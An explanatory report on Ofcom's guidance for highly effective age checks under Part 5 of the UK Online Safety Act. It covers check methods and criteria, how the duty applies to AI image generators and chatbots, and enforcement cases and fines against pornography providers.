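# Ofcom's Part 5 guidance on age checks for online pornography, including AI-generated pornography

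## What Part 5 requires and what makes an age check "highly effective"

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the United Kingdom's main law on harmful material online. It places duties on those who run websites and apps, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces them. Part 5 of the Act covers pornography that a service publishes itself, rather than pornography its users upload. Anyone who runs such a service must check visitors' ages and keep children (everyone under 18) away from the material. The duty also applies to some AI tools that produce pornography on request.

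When Ofcom issued its rules in January 2025, its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, complained that many services either did not ask for a user's age or used checks that were easy to avoid. In *Age checks to protect children online* (2025), Ofcom also cited research by the Children's Commissioner for England, which found that among young people who had seen online pornography, the average age when they first saw it was 13, and one in ten had seen it by the age of nine.

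### Part 5 services and Part 3 services

The Act classifies pornography by who controls it, and Part 5 applies when the provider has editorial control over the nature, selection or presentation of the content, according to Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025). If a film studio sells subscriptions to its own videos, its site is a Part 5 service because the studio decides what appears there. The same goes for a performer who posts videos on a website she runs, or a company that offers explicit games on its own site.

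A "tube site" hosts videos that its users upload, which makes it a user-to-user service. It therefore falls under Part 3 of the Act, as do social networks, fan platforms and search engines. Some sites fall under both Parts. If the owner of a tube site adds a premium section with videos it publishes itself, Part 5 covers that section while Part 3 covers the user uploads.

Section 81 of the Act sets out the age-check duty for Part 5 services, and section 12 sets out the one for user-to-user services that allow pornography, which fall under Part 3. Ofcom applies the same standard of age check under both, so the distinction makes little difference to users. For providers, the duties began on different dates and involve different paperwork. A Part 3 service must assess whether children are likely to use it, while a Part 5 service doesn't need to do this but must keep a written record of its age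 checks.

Part 5 does not cover text-only pornography, paid-for advertisements, search results, or on-demand programme services, which come under the Communications Act 2003. It applies only to services with a link to the UK, either through a "significant number" of UK users or because the UK is one of their target markets. The Online Safety Act does not define "significant". Ofcom interprets it in proportion to the service, so being small does not exempt a site, and advises providers in doubt to err on the side of caution.

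### When the duties began

The Part 5 duties applied from 17 January 2025, one day after Ofcom published its final guidance on them. The section 12 duty on user-to-user services followed on 25 July 2025. So in March 2025, a studio's pay site with no age check was already in breach, while a tube site that carried only user uploads did not yet have to comply with section 12.

Many accounts give July 2025 as the start date for all the age-check requirements. CADE's *UK regulator issues guidance on age checks for pornography websites*, a news item from a digital-policy project, gives 25 July 2025 as the date of the requirement for all services that provide access to pornography. A legal note from the European Audiovisual Observatory also treats July as the milestone for services that make pornography available to UK users.

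Ofcom's wording probably encouraged the mistake. In the headline points of its January 2025 announcement, Ofcom told pornography services to introduce checks "by July 2025 at latest", and only further down did it explain that the Act sets different deadlines for different providers. A year later, Ofcom's *Age checks* (2026) opened with the statement that all sites allowing pornography have needed checks since 25 July 2025. That is true, since both duties were in force by then, but a reader could easily conclude that nothing applied before. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), a web page last updated in June 2025, gives both dates, but its wording that Part 5 services "must take steps from" 17 January is softer than the guidance, which requires them to comply from that day.

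### The two tests in section 81

Section 81 requires a provider to use age assurance to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter its pornography. Age assurance covers age verification, which relies on evidence such as a passport or bank record, and age estimation, which infers an age, for example from a face. Section 81 also sets a standard for the check itself: both the type of check and the provider's way of using it must be "highly effective" at telling children from adults.

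A site can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. For example, a site with an excellent passport check can correctly tell adults from children but still show children pornography through explicit previews on its landing page. Such a site lacks an effective access control, Ofcom's term for the mechanism that keeps out anyone who has not passed the check. The word "normally" gives providers some leeway. Ofcom acknowledges that some children may get round a check, and a single child doing so does not prove a breach. Neither the Act nor Ofcom specifies how many children would have to do so to prove one.

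A provider's legal duty, and its risk of a fine, come from section 81, not from the guidance that section 82 requires Ofcom to publish. In the guidance, Ofcom explains how it will normally judge whether a provider has met that duty, and gives examples of what it would probably treat as a breach. A provider may use a method that Ofcom has not listed if it can show that the result is highly effective. Neither a listed method nor a certificate guarantees compliance, and a provider that buys its check from an outside company remains responsible for it.

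The Act itself requires providers to keep an easily understood written record of which kinds of age assurance they use, how they use them, and how they took account of privacy law in choosing them. Ofcom expects providers to name any outside supplier, date each version, and keep old versions for at least three years. The record should contain no personal data, and the Act does not require providers to log the result of anyone's check. Providers must also publish a summary of the methods and how they work. Ofcom wants users to be able to read the summary before they take the check, and advises leaving out commercial secrets and anything that would help people get around the checks.

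### Accepted and rejected methods

Ofcom lists seven methods as capable of being highly effective. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) shows how many of 32 services offered each one. Ofcom used its legal powers to question these services: 19 pornography, nine social media and four dating services. The sample is not representative, and most of the services offered several methods.

| Method | How it works | Share of the 32 services offering it |
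|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from the features of a face | 91% |
| Photo-ID matching | Software compares an identity document with an image of the user | 84% |
| Digital identity services | The user shares a proof of age stored in, for example, a digital wallet | 38% |
| Credit card checks | The issuing bank confirms a valid card, which only adults can obtain in the UK | 34% |
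| Email-based age estimation | Software looks at where else the user's email address has been in use, such as with a mortgage lender | 22% |
| Mobile network checks | The network confirms that the phone's filter on adult content is off, which requires proof of age | 9% |
| Open banking | The user's bank confirms that the user is over 18, without sharing a date of birth | 6% |

Three practices do not count as highly effective age checks, at least on their own. Asking users to state their age, whether by typing a date of birth or ticking a box, is not age assurance at all under the Act. Ofcom also rejects payment methods that children can use, such as debit cards, and terms of service or warnings that only say a site is for adults.

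Email-based estimation was a late addition. In *Age Assurance and Children's Access* (2025), the statement of reasons that accompanied the guidance, Ofcom says it relied on evidence from the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, and Verifymy, an age-check company. Both are interested parties, so independent tests would strengthen the case for the method.

Ofcom rejected several other proposed methods. It left out checks against credit reference files and the electoral roll, as well as physical tokens bought in shops, because they do not usually show that the details belong to the person using them. They may still form part of a larger process. Age inference estimates a user's age from their behaviour on the service, which takes time, but a Part 5 service must establish whether the user is an adult before it shows any content. Parental consent and parental controls are also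 unsuitable because their absence does not show that a user is an adult, even though their presence may suggest that the user is a child.

### The four criteria

A method that is capable of being highly effective still has to work in practice. Ofcom expects the provider's whole process to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair.

Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age under laboratory conditions. For a method that sorts people into adults and children, one suitable measure is the true positive rate, where a "positive" is a child:

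true positive rate = children correctly identified ÷ all children tested

If 1,000 children take a test and the software recognises 950 of them as children, the rate is 95% and 50 children get through. A provider fails this criterion if, for example, it installs a system without checking such figures and the system then routinely lets children in.

Robustness is how well the method works in practice, including in bad lighting, on cheap cameras and when teenagers try to get past it. Ofcom's clearest example of failure is a face scan that accepts a still picture of an adult. The usual remedy is liveness detection, which tests that a real person, not a photograph or recording, is in front of the camera. If a check relies on a document, phone number, email address or credit card, the provider needs a way to confirm that it belongs to the user, such as a one-time passcode. Ofcom asks providers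 to counter tricks that are easily accessible to children and that children can reasonably be expected to use, which is a lower standard than stopping every forger. A provider that recommends using a VPN to avoid the check would fail outright.

Reliability means that the same input gives the same or a similar result, and that the result rests on trustworthy evidence. Ofcom describes a failure in which a system recognises a user as a child on one occasion but not on another. This is mainly a problem for systems that use machine learning, since bank and credit card checks do not vary in this way. Machine learning systems can also perform worse as their users come to differ from the people in their training data.

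Fairness concerns bias in the method itself. Ofcom gives the example of a face-estimation system that is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and so more often wrongly admits children or refuses adults from those groups. Providers should train and test such systems on data that reflect the population, and compare error rates by characteristics such as race and sex. The guidance gives formal examples of non-compliance for technical accuracy and robustness but not for reliability or fairness, so providers have less information about what those last two criteria require.

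Ofcom adds that checks should be easy to use and that providers should consider offering more than one, since many adults have no credit card or passport. By July 2026 it had found that most of the 32 services had considered accuracy figures, often from outside testers, and had taken steps against deception, but that some had left out liveness detection or a challenge age.

### Why there is no pass mark

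None of the criteria sets a numerical minimum, which was among the most disputed points in the consultation. Several respondents wanted one. The children's charity NSPCC proposed that a check should correctly identify 95% of under-18s. The Age Verification Providers Association wanted services to keep out more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which tests these products, suggested a "classification accuracy" of 99%, and Barnardo's, another children's charity, pointed to a true positive rate of 99.91% in a paper by Yoti, a company that sells face estimation. The worry behind these figures was that without a minimum, services would buy the cheapest and weakest check, in a "race to the bottom". Some respondents, including Barnardo's and two members of the House of Lords, argued that Parliament had expected a standard close to proof beyond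 reasonable doubt.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, supported Ofcom's approach, preferring several related criteria to a single accuracy score. A group of individual respondents thought it nearly impossible to set any benchmark. The dating company Match Group said testing would be difficult because most services have no worldwide sample of under-age people on whom to test a system.

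Ofcom declined to set a threshold "at this time" because it had little independent evidence on how the methods perform, and no common way of testing them or industry standard to compare them against. Results for face estimation vary with image quality, sex, skin tone and expression, so the same product can score differently in different tests. Ofcom also feared that an early threshold would exclude methods that were still improving. The Age Check Certification Scheme disagreed about the evidence and cited its own 2023 report on measuring these technologies. Ofcom, which had published that report jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded from it that measurement was complex and needed more research.

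Ofcom seems to have the stronger argument on measurement. The proposed figures do not all measure the same thing, and some could be very misleading. The guidance defines accuracy as the share of all results that are correct. On a test group of 9,900 adults and 100 children, a system that admitted everybody would be 99% accurate and would stop no children. This is a reason to choose the measure carefully, but it does not resolve the worry about weak checks. A true positive rate on an agreed set of test images would avoid the problem, and Ofcom accepts that thresholds of some kind may later supplement its criteria. Until then, a provider cannot be sure in advance that its check is good enough, and Ofcom has to make its case separately for each service.

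### The challenge age

Face estimation and other methods that infer an age are least useful for users close to 18, because a small error can classify a child as an adult. Ofcom therefore tells providers to set a challenge age above 18, as British shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling them alcohol. A user whose estimated age is below the challenge age must pass another check, preferably one that is more accurate for people of about that age.

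Suppose tests show a significant risk that the software misjudges a 17-year-old's age by up to seven years. The user could then appear to be as old as 24. With a challenge age of 25, the software would still send this user to a second check. With a challenge age of 23, a 17-year-old who appears to be 23 or 24 would get in. Ofcom describes the gap in its example as an eight-year buffer and gives 18 as the relevant age, but 25 is eight years above 17 and only seven above 18. Yoti's own response described a threshold of 25 as a seven-year buffer.

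A high threshold inconveniences young adults. If the same margin of error held at older ages, a 31-year-old could appear to be 24 and have to produce a document. One respondent warned that high thresholds would push frustrated adults towards VPNs, and iProov, a company that sells identity checks, objected that each extra check gives an attacker another point to exploit. The Children's Commissioner for England wanted a threshold of 25 or 30. Yoti estimated that a threshold of 23 would let through fewer than 0.5% of 15- to 17-year-olds, and one of 25 fewer than 0.2%, though Yoti sells age checks.

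Ofcom first suggested only that providers "could consider" a challenge age. In its final guidance, Ofcom says they should use one whenever they estimate age, set at a level that suits the accuracy of their system. Two of the pornography services that Ofcom questioned for its 2026 report used at least one face-estimation product without a challenge age, and one of them called its product a "no threshold model". Ofcom replied that where a challenge age is not technically feasible, the service must show that it uses an equally effective alternative.

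### Where the check must stand

A good check in the wrong place does not satisfy section 81. No pornography may be visible before or during the check, so a provider must either put the check at the entrance or make sure that whatever a visitor sees first is not pornographic. In January 2026 Ofcom described four arrangements that it had found on pornography sites:

- **Front gate:** the visitor sees a blank landing page until the check is complete.
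- **Blur gate:** the visitor sees blurred images, sometimes with readable titles, and meets the check on clicking one.
- **Image gate:** the images are clear, often of people in underwear or suggestive poses, and a preview may play under the cursor. The check again comes with a click.
- **In-video gate:** the visitor can start a video and meets the check partway through, usually just before any nudity.

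Ofcom considers the front gate the safest, both for user uploads and for a provider's own material. The Act defines content as pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Nudity is not necessary, so a picture of a clothed model under an explicit title may qualify, as may the opening minutes of a sex film. A site with a front gate never has to decide such cases. With a blur gate, the blurring must be strong enough, and cover enough of the page, that what remains is not pornographic. With an image gate, every picture and preview shown before the age check must be non-pornographic, including its title. Ofcom regards the in-video gate as perhaps the riskiest, because a video made solely for arousal is still pornographic if it stops before anyone undresses.

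The other gates are not unlawful in themselves. A site with heavy blurring and neutral titles could also meet the duty, though with more risk of getting something wrong, so CADE goes too far in calling the front gate "the compliant standard". In early April 2026, 42% of the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample had a front gate, 37% an image gate and 21% a blur gate. None used an in-video gate, and Ofcom thinks this may be because of its published concerns.

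## When AI-generated pornography falls under the duty

A film studio that puts its own videos on its website has clearly published them. It is less clear whether anyone has published anything when a user asks an image generator for a picture that nobody else sees. Parliament settled most of this question by combining several definitions in the Act, and Ofcom's guidance explains how the regulator interprets them.

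### The legal argument

For section 81 to apply to a picture from an AI tool, four things must be true:

1. The picture is pornographic content. The definition in section 236, which turns on whether content appears to have been produced mainly for sexual arousal, does not require a camera or a real performer, and in paragraph 3.6 of the guidance Ofcom confirms that AI-generated and animated images may qualify.
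2. The picture is published or displayed on the service. Section 79(6) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* extends this phrase to content that an automated tool generates on the service in response to a prompt, even if only the user who typed the prompt can see or hear it, "no matter for how short a time".
3. The provider is responsible for it. Section 79(2) covers content that appears by means of a tool the provider makes available, and section 226(15) treats whoever makes the tool available as having control over what it generates.
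4. The service has links with the UK under section 80(4), and no exemption applies.

The Part 5 duty normally depends on who controls the content. The user of an image generator chooses the subject, so without section 226(15) a company could argue that the user was in control and that it had only supplied software.

The definition of pornography is more open to dispute. It depends on the purpose for which the content was produced, but software has no purpose of its own, and the user who generates a picture may have any purpose. Under the Act, the test is what it is reasonable to assume from the content itself, so Ofcom would probably judge a picture by its appearance rather than the user's intent. This is an inference from the Act's wording, as Ofcom's guidance does not discuss the point.

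A foreign company can easily meet the UK-links test. UK users count towards a "significant number" even if they have not registered, and Ofcom lists marketing aimed at UK users, a UK domain or telephone number, and revenue from UK users through subscriptions or advertising as possible signs that the UK is a target market. An American company that sells image credits to British customers could therefore fall under Part 5 even if those customers are a small part of its business. Section 80(8) limits the duty to the design, operation and use of the service in the UK, so the company need not check the ages of its users elsewhere. The Act also exempts some internal business services, which could include an image generator on a company's intranet.

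### Generators built for pornography and general image tools

If a service with UK links has a generator designed to make pornography, Ofcom's view is that "this aspect of the service" falls under Part 5. A company with an ordinary picture editor and a separate explicit mode could presumably require age checks only for the explicit mode.

Many image generators have other purposes but can still produce pornography. Ofcom tells their providers to find out whether their tool is capable of this. A provider that finds it is can either put the tool behind an age check or prevent it from making such images. Ofcom suggests four safeguards for prevention:

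- Keyword blockers refuse prompts that contain terms associated with pornography. They are simple, but users can try misspellings and euphemisms.
- Content classifiers examine the output and withhold anything that looks pornographic, so they can catch an explicit picture that came from an innocent prompt.
- Training-data filtering removes pornography from the images on which the developer trains the model. It works best before training, so it is of little use to a company that has bought a finished model.
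- Red teaming, or adversarial testing, means that testers deliberately try to make the tool produce pornography. It prevents nothing by itself, but it shows the provider where the other safeguards fail.

Ofcom judges these measures by whether they prevent the tool from creating pornography. A ban in the terms of service is not enough on its own, because the tool will still create pornography for a user who ignores the ban.

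This standard is demanding, and the guidance gives no acceptable failure rate. The word "normally" in section 81 gives services under Part 5 some leeway, but Ofcom gives none for the safeguards that keep a tool outside Part 5. If a filter fails once in a hundred thousand prompts, the service has, on a literal reading, displayed pornography without an age check. Ofcom would be unlikely to pursue such a rare failure, but a provider cannot tell from the guidance how many failures Ofcom would tolerate.

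Ofcom's emphasis on what a tool can generate also goes slightly further than the Act. Section 80(2) applies only where pornography "is published or displayed" on a service. The difference hardly matters for a popular tool, since some user will soon ask it for pornography.

### Chatbots that produce pictures, sound or text

Part 5 can apply to a chatbot built into a larger service as well as to one with its own website. Ofcom gives the example of a chatbot on a social media or pornography service that can generate audio-visual content. So a social network may have Part 3 duties for its users' posts and Part 5 duties for the explicit pictures its chatbot makes privately for one user.

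Section 79(4) excludes from the duty content that consists only of text, or of text with emoji, symbols or a GIF that is not itself pornographic. A chatbot that writes erotic stories or engages in sexual roleplay through typed messages therefore needs no age check under Part 5, however explicit the messages are.

The exclusion may not cover explicit text that is read aloud or sent with a picture. This matters most to companion apps, which may add a voice or pictures to a text chat. Section 79(6) refers to content that is "visible or audible", and Ofcom lists audio among the forms that Part 5 covers. If a chatbot reads an explicit message aloud, the spoken version is no longer only text, so it probably needs an age check even though the typed version does not. The exclusion mentions GIFs, emoji and symbols but not photographs, so an explicit message sent with a harmless portrait of the chatbot's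 character may also fall outside it, depending on whether the message and the portrait count as one piece of content. Both points are inferences from the Act's wording, and Ofcom addresses neither in the guidance.

### Output that users share

Section 79(7) excludes user-generated content from Part 5. If people can share what they generate with other users of the same service, Ofcom considers that part of the service more likely to fall under Part 3. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* that Ofcom has also said a chatbot with such a sharing function is a user-to-user service, whether the chatbot is the main feature or part of a social network.

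Part 3 imposes duties that Part 5 does not, including some on illegal content. A site with a private generator and a gallery of its users' pictures would have duties under both Parts.

### Models on the user's own computer

Anyone can download some image models and run them offline. Ofcom's guidance does not discuss these models, and the Act's wording suggests that Part 5 does not cover what they produce. Part 5 applies to internet services, which section 228 defines as services made available by means of the internet, and section 79(6) concerns content generated "on the service". When a model runs offline, the picture appears on the user's machine and no service displays it.

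A site that only offers AI models for download probably falls outside the duty. Section 79(2) covers tools that a provider makes available on its service, and a download site does make a tool available, but the subsection also requires the pornography itself to be published or displayed on the service. A download site would still need an age check if it displayed its own explicit sample pictures, and so would an app that sent users' prompts to a company's servers and returned pornographic images. The gap is therefore probably limited to models that run entirely on the user's device. It is still significant, because a person who has the model's files can often remove the developer's safeguards.

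### Undress.cc, Joi.com and Grok

Ofcom has taken action over three AI services, and only one case has ended in a fine. Undress.cc is a nudification site, which turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. On 20 November 2025 Ofcom (2025) fined its provider, Itai Tech Ltd, £50,000 for failing to use highly effective age checks and another £5,000 for not complying with a formal request for information. In setting the larger fine, Ofcom took into account that the company had blocked UK internet addresses shortly after the investigation began.

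Ofcom did not name the section that Itai Tech had breached. Section 81 is the most likely, since a nudification tool makes a picture for the person who asks for it, and Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* focused at first on Part 5. The block on UK visitors limits what Ofcom can do next. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Oliver Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, explained that Ofcom can start seeking a court order against a site only while a breach continues. It therefore cannot do so once a site has blocked UK users, even if the site could easily return.

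Joi.com, which offers AI companion characters, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom opened an investigation into its provider, Novi Ltd, on 15 January 2026. This is a Part 3 case, although the site generates its content with AI. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) concerns the section 12 duty to keep children from pornography and the section 36 duty to assess whether children are likely to use the service and record the assessment. Ofcom must therefore regard Joi.com as at least partly a user-to-user service, presumably because its users can share some content with each other, though it has not explained why. The case was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision since.

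Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, is available as a standalone service and through an account on the social network X. In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using the account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns only Part 3 duties because X is a user-to-user service.

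On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, reach pornography on X that was meant to be behind an age check. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no findings on whether X had met its duties to children and may return to the question.

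On 3 February 2026 Ofcom (2026) said it was considering whether to investigate xAI's standalone Grok service under Part 5, which requires services that publish pornography to use age checks to keep children from seeing it. It was not investigating xAI "at this time". It also said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images, such as deepfakes, by the standalone service because of the way the Act relates to chatbots.

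### Criticism of the Act's treatment of chatbots

In the same statement, Ofcom said that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornographic content. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), called this a "legal loophole". Another firm, CMS, was more favourable in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, concluding that the Act lets Ofcom deal with problems that used to fall between civil and criminal law, but that the xAI episode showed the Act's limits.

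The critics have a good case, though it is weaker for pornographic images than for other chatbot output. Part 5 already covers a private chatbot that makes explicit pictures, but not one that sends a child explicit messages. Ofcom also has no power under Part 3 over other kinds of harmful material that a chatbot produces in a private conversation without searching the internet. Ofcom replied that it can act only on harms the Act covers, that any change is up to Government and Parliament, and that it was supporting the Government's work on chatbots.

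The Government promised in February 2026 to close the loophole, as PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* reported. The House of Lords voted on 18 March to go further by making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the Government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Law firms have since described the resulting Crime and Policing Act 2026 differently. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes a chatbot offence in its summary, while Osborne Clarke lists no such offence and says the new law "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots.

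Both firms agree that ministers gained a power to change the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that the new section 216A lets ministers extend the Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. Before the bill passed, Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported concern about the power's breadth, since ministers could amend any provision of the Act.

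The power is wide, but it seems poorly suited to closing the gap in Part 5 because an erotic text conversation is not usually illegal content. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 looks more useful because it lets ministers require specified internet services to restrict children's access to the service or to particular features. The Government's consultation, which closed on 26 May, included minimum ages for AI chatbots among its options. Section 79 still contained the exclusion for text in June 2026. Ofcom has continued to study the subject and published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), in November.

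### Whether the images themselves are lawful

The age-check duty can restrict who sees a lawful image, but an age check does not make an unlawful image lawful. Other laws make it a crime to possess sexual images of children, whether real or artificial, and to share intimate images of anyone without consent. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*. The offence comes from section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, another law firm, Wiggin, says the offence was brought into force because of the Grok controversy, after critics had accused the Government of delay for months.

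Some pornography is now illegal even on a site that checks every visitor's age. Possessing or sharing certain images of strangulation, suffocation or simulated incest became an offence on 6 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). The Ministry of Justice (2026) guidance on these offences applies to England and Wales.

The most important change for nudification tools came into force on 29 June 2026. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use in creating fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant did so for that use, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, the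 director is guilty too. In October the Home Office (2026) issued guidance to the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*. The 2026 Act creates a separate offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

Section 66I defines a "thing" to include a program, a service and information in electronic form. It can therefore apply to a nudification model that people download and run at home, which Part 5 probably does not cover. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from creating fake intimate images of people without their consent. An age check would not be enough, because it establishes only that the user is an adult, not that the person in the picture has consented.

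## Investigations and fines

Ofcom enforces section 81 (the Part 5 duty) and section 12 (the duty on sites with user uploads) using the same powers and procedure. Most of the companies it has fined run sites with user uploads, so few of the fines are for breaches of Part 5.

### How a case proceeds

When Ofcom opens an investigation, it usually names the provider and the sites it suspects. It can then send the provider an information notice, a formal demand under section 100 of the Act for facts such as a full list of its pornographic sites. A provider that fails to answer in time breaches section 102(8), even if its age checks comply, and many companies have received a second fine for this reason. Ofcom can also inspect business premises and interview staff, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*, though these powers are hard to use against a company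 with no UK office.

If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that the provider broke the law, it issues a provisional notice of contravention with its evidence and proposed action. In the cases below, providers had 20 working days to respond. Ofcom then decides whether to issue a confirmation decision, which is its final finding. In that decision, Ofcom can fine the provider, order it to take particular steps, and add a daily penalty for delay.

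The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the 10% limit applies only to providers with more than £180 million of such revenue. Ofcom considers the size and turnover of the service when setting the amount, as it explained when it fined a small studio (Ofcom, 2026). The money goes to the Treasury.

In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". A court can order payment companies or advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it in the UK. The court cannot close a site worldwide (Ofcom, *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine*, 2026). It can also make an interim order in urgent cases, but Griffiths said in his letter to the House of Lords committee that this would in practice require about as much evidence as a full order.

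### The enforcement programme

On 16 January 2025, the day it published the Part 5 guidance, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme that at first covered only Part 5 services. The next day it wrote to hundreds of providers that together ran thousands of sites and asked for their plans by early March. In May Ofcom reported that around 40 services had initially replied, with plans for about 1,300 sites. The plans included face estimation, credit card paywalls and landing pages with no explicit content, and a few services had blocked UK visitors instead.

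Ofcom received only 40 replies to hundreds of letters, although the providers that replied had more than 30 sites each on average. Ofcom also said that most of the largest Part 5 services had confirmed they were introducing checks or were about to. At the same time, it opened its first two investigations, into Itai Tech, which provides the nudification site Undress.cc, and Score Internet Group, which runs the studio site Scoreland.com.

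Ofcom extended the programme to sites with user uploads on 25 July 2025, when the section 12 duty began. Five days later it opened investigations into five providers that together ran 35 sites. It added five more providers in September and another five in November. It gave priority to sites that posed a high risk of harm or had many users, including those whose audience had grown sharply since July. Some of the providers added in September had told Ofcom they would introduce checks, but Ofcom found none when it visited their sites from the UK.

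Ofcom has closed some cases without deciding whether the provider broke the law. It dropped its investigation into Trendio, which had 11 sites, after the company showed that it had taken steps in good faith to comply by the deadline. It also dropped one into Duplanto, the provider of pornhaven.ai, which had blocked UK visitors shortly after the duty began.

In its July 2026 report on age assurance, Ofcom counted 23 investigations into the providers of 88 services. It found that 73% of those services had since introduced age checks or blocked UK users, and it had fined seven providers. By early December, it had opened at least one more investigation, into the owner of Pornhub, and had fined 12 pornography providers in total. That total excludes the forum 4chan, although Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules* lists a failure to use age checks for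 pornography among 4chan's several breaches.

### First Time Videos

First Time Videos LLC runs two studio sites, FTVGirls.com and FTVMilfs.com, and Ofcom's case against it is based only on Part 5. Ofcom opened the investigation on 10 June 2025, almost five months after the duty began, because the company appeared to have taken no steps to introduce highly effective checks. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into whether First Time Videos LLC has failed to comply* (2025), the regulator sent an information notice in December, widened the case when the company did not answer, and issued its provisional decision on 30 March 2026.

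On 18 June Ofcom decided that the company had breached section 81 and fined it £80,000, but did not fine it separately over the information notice. The company blocked visitors with UK internet addresses, told Ofcom that it would introduce highly effective age checks, and paid the fine. Ofcom closed the case on 30 September 2026.

Ofcom took just over a year from opening the case to imposing the fine, which seems slow for two sites that appeared to have done nothing to comply. The company's block on UK visitors keeps out adults as well as children, and the duty will still apply if the company lifts it.

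### AVS Group

Ofcom opened an investigation into AVS Group Ltd under section 12 on 30 July 2025. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025), from 25 July to at least 25 November, some of the company's 18 sites had age checks that were not highly effective and the rest had none.

The inadequate check asked visitors to upload a photo but had no liveness detection, so a child could upload a picture of an adult. This flaw is close to the clearest example in Ofcom's guidance of a check that is not robust, and Ofcom concluded that the method could not be highly effective.

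Ofcom could reach that conclusion from the design of the check, without establishing how many children had got past it, so the lack of a numerical pass mark was no obstacle. It could be an obstacle in a case about a check that does have liveness detection but makes too many errors, because Ofcom and the provider could disagree about how many errors the law allows.

In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS £1 million for the age-check breach and £50,000 for not answering an information notice. It gave the company 72 hours to fix its remaining sites before a penalty of £1,000 a day began. AVS then introduced age checks on all 18 sites, and Ofcom considered these checks capable of being highly effective. The daily penalty came to £8,000. A separate penalty of £300 a day for withholding information ran for its full 60 days and reached £18,000. When Ofcom last updated the case page, on 9 March 2026, it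 had not received the two main fines or the £8,000, and the £18,000 was not yet due.

### Aylo and Pornhub

Aylo, which owns Pornhub, introduced age checks for UK visitors in July 2025. In February 2026 it blocked new UK users but kept access open to those who had already passed a check. *Ofcom fines porn company £1.35m over ‘child protection’ failures*, an article by the campaign group the Christian Institute, says Aylo blocked new users "rather than complying with age-verification rules". This is misleading because Aylo had been running checks for six months, and a provider can lawfully respond to the age-check duty by blocking users.

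Aylo argues that age checks should take place on the user's phone or computer. The maker of the device or its operating system would establish the user's age once, and every website would rely on the result. Aylo's main reason is that checks on each site affect only the sites that comply, so users can go to sites that do not. It also says a single check on the device would spare people from giving personal data to each site.

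Ofcom replied that technology companies are free to develop device-level checks, provided they can show that these are highly effective. Until then, a pornography service must either check ages itself or keep UK users out.

Aylo has a reasonable point about sites that ignore the law, but its proposal would move much of the cost and responsibility from pornography companies to device makers. It would also have to prevent an adult's proof of age from unlocking a shared family tablet for a child. Sections 12 and 81 impose duties on service providers, so Ofcom could not use them to make a phone manufacturer take part. Ofcom has nevertheless moved some way towards this idea. In October 2026 it concluded that app stores could make more use of highly effective age assurance, although the Act does not currently regulate them, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

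On 23 September 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Aylo had complied with its duties to prevent children from encountering pornography (Ofcom, 2026). Aylo could still be found in breach despite the restriction on new users, because Pornhub still has UK users and Ofcom can also penalise past failures. Ofcom does not appear to have announced any findings yet.

### The other fines

Where the table shows two amounts, the first is for the lack of age checks and the second for failing to answer an information notice. A single amount is the total.

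| Provider | Date | Fine | Sections of the Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick Online Entertainment | 12 February 2026 | £800,000 + £30,000 | 12 and 102(8) | Introduced checks after the provisional decision |
| 8579 LLC | 23 February 2026 | £1,350,000 + £50,000 | 12 and 102(8) | One site still in breach at the time of the decision; four others now name a new provider |
| Youngtek Solutions | 27 May 2026 | £500,000 + £100,000 | 12 and 102(8) | Had introduced checks by 22 September 2025 |
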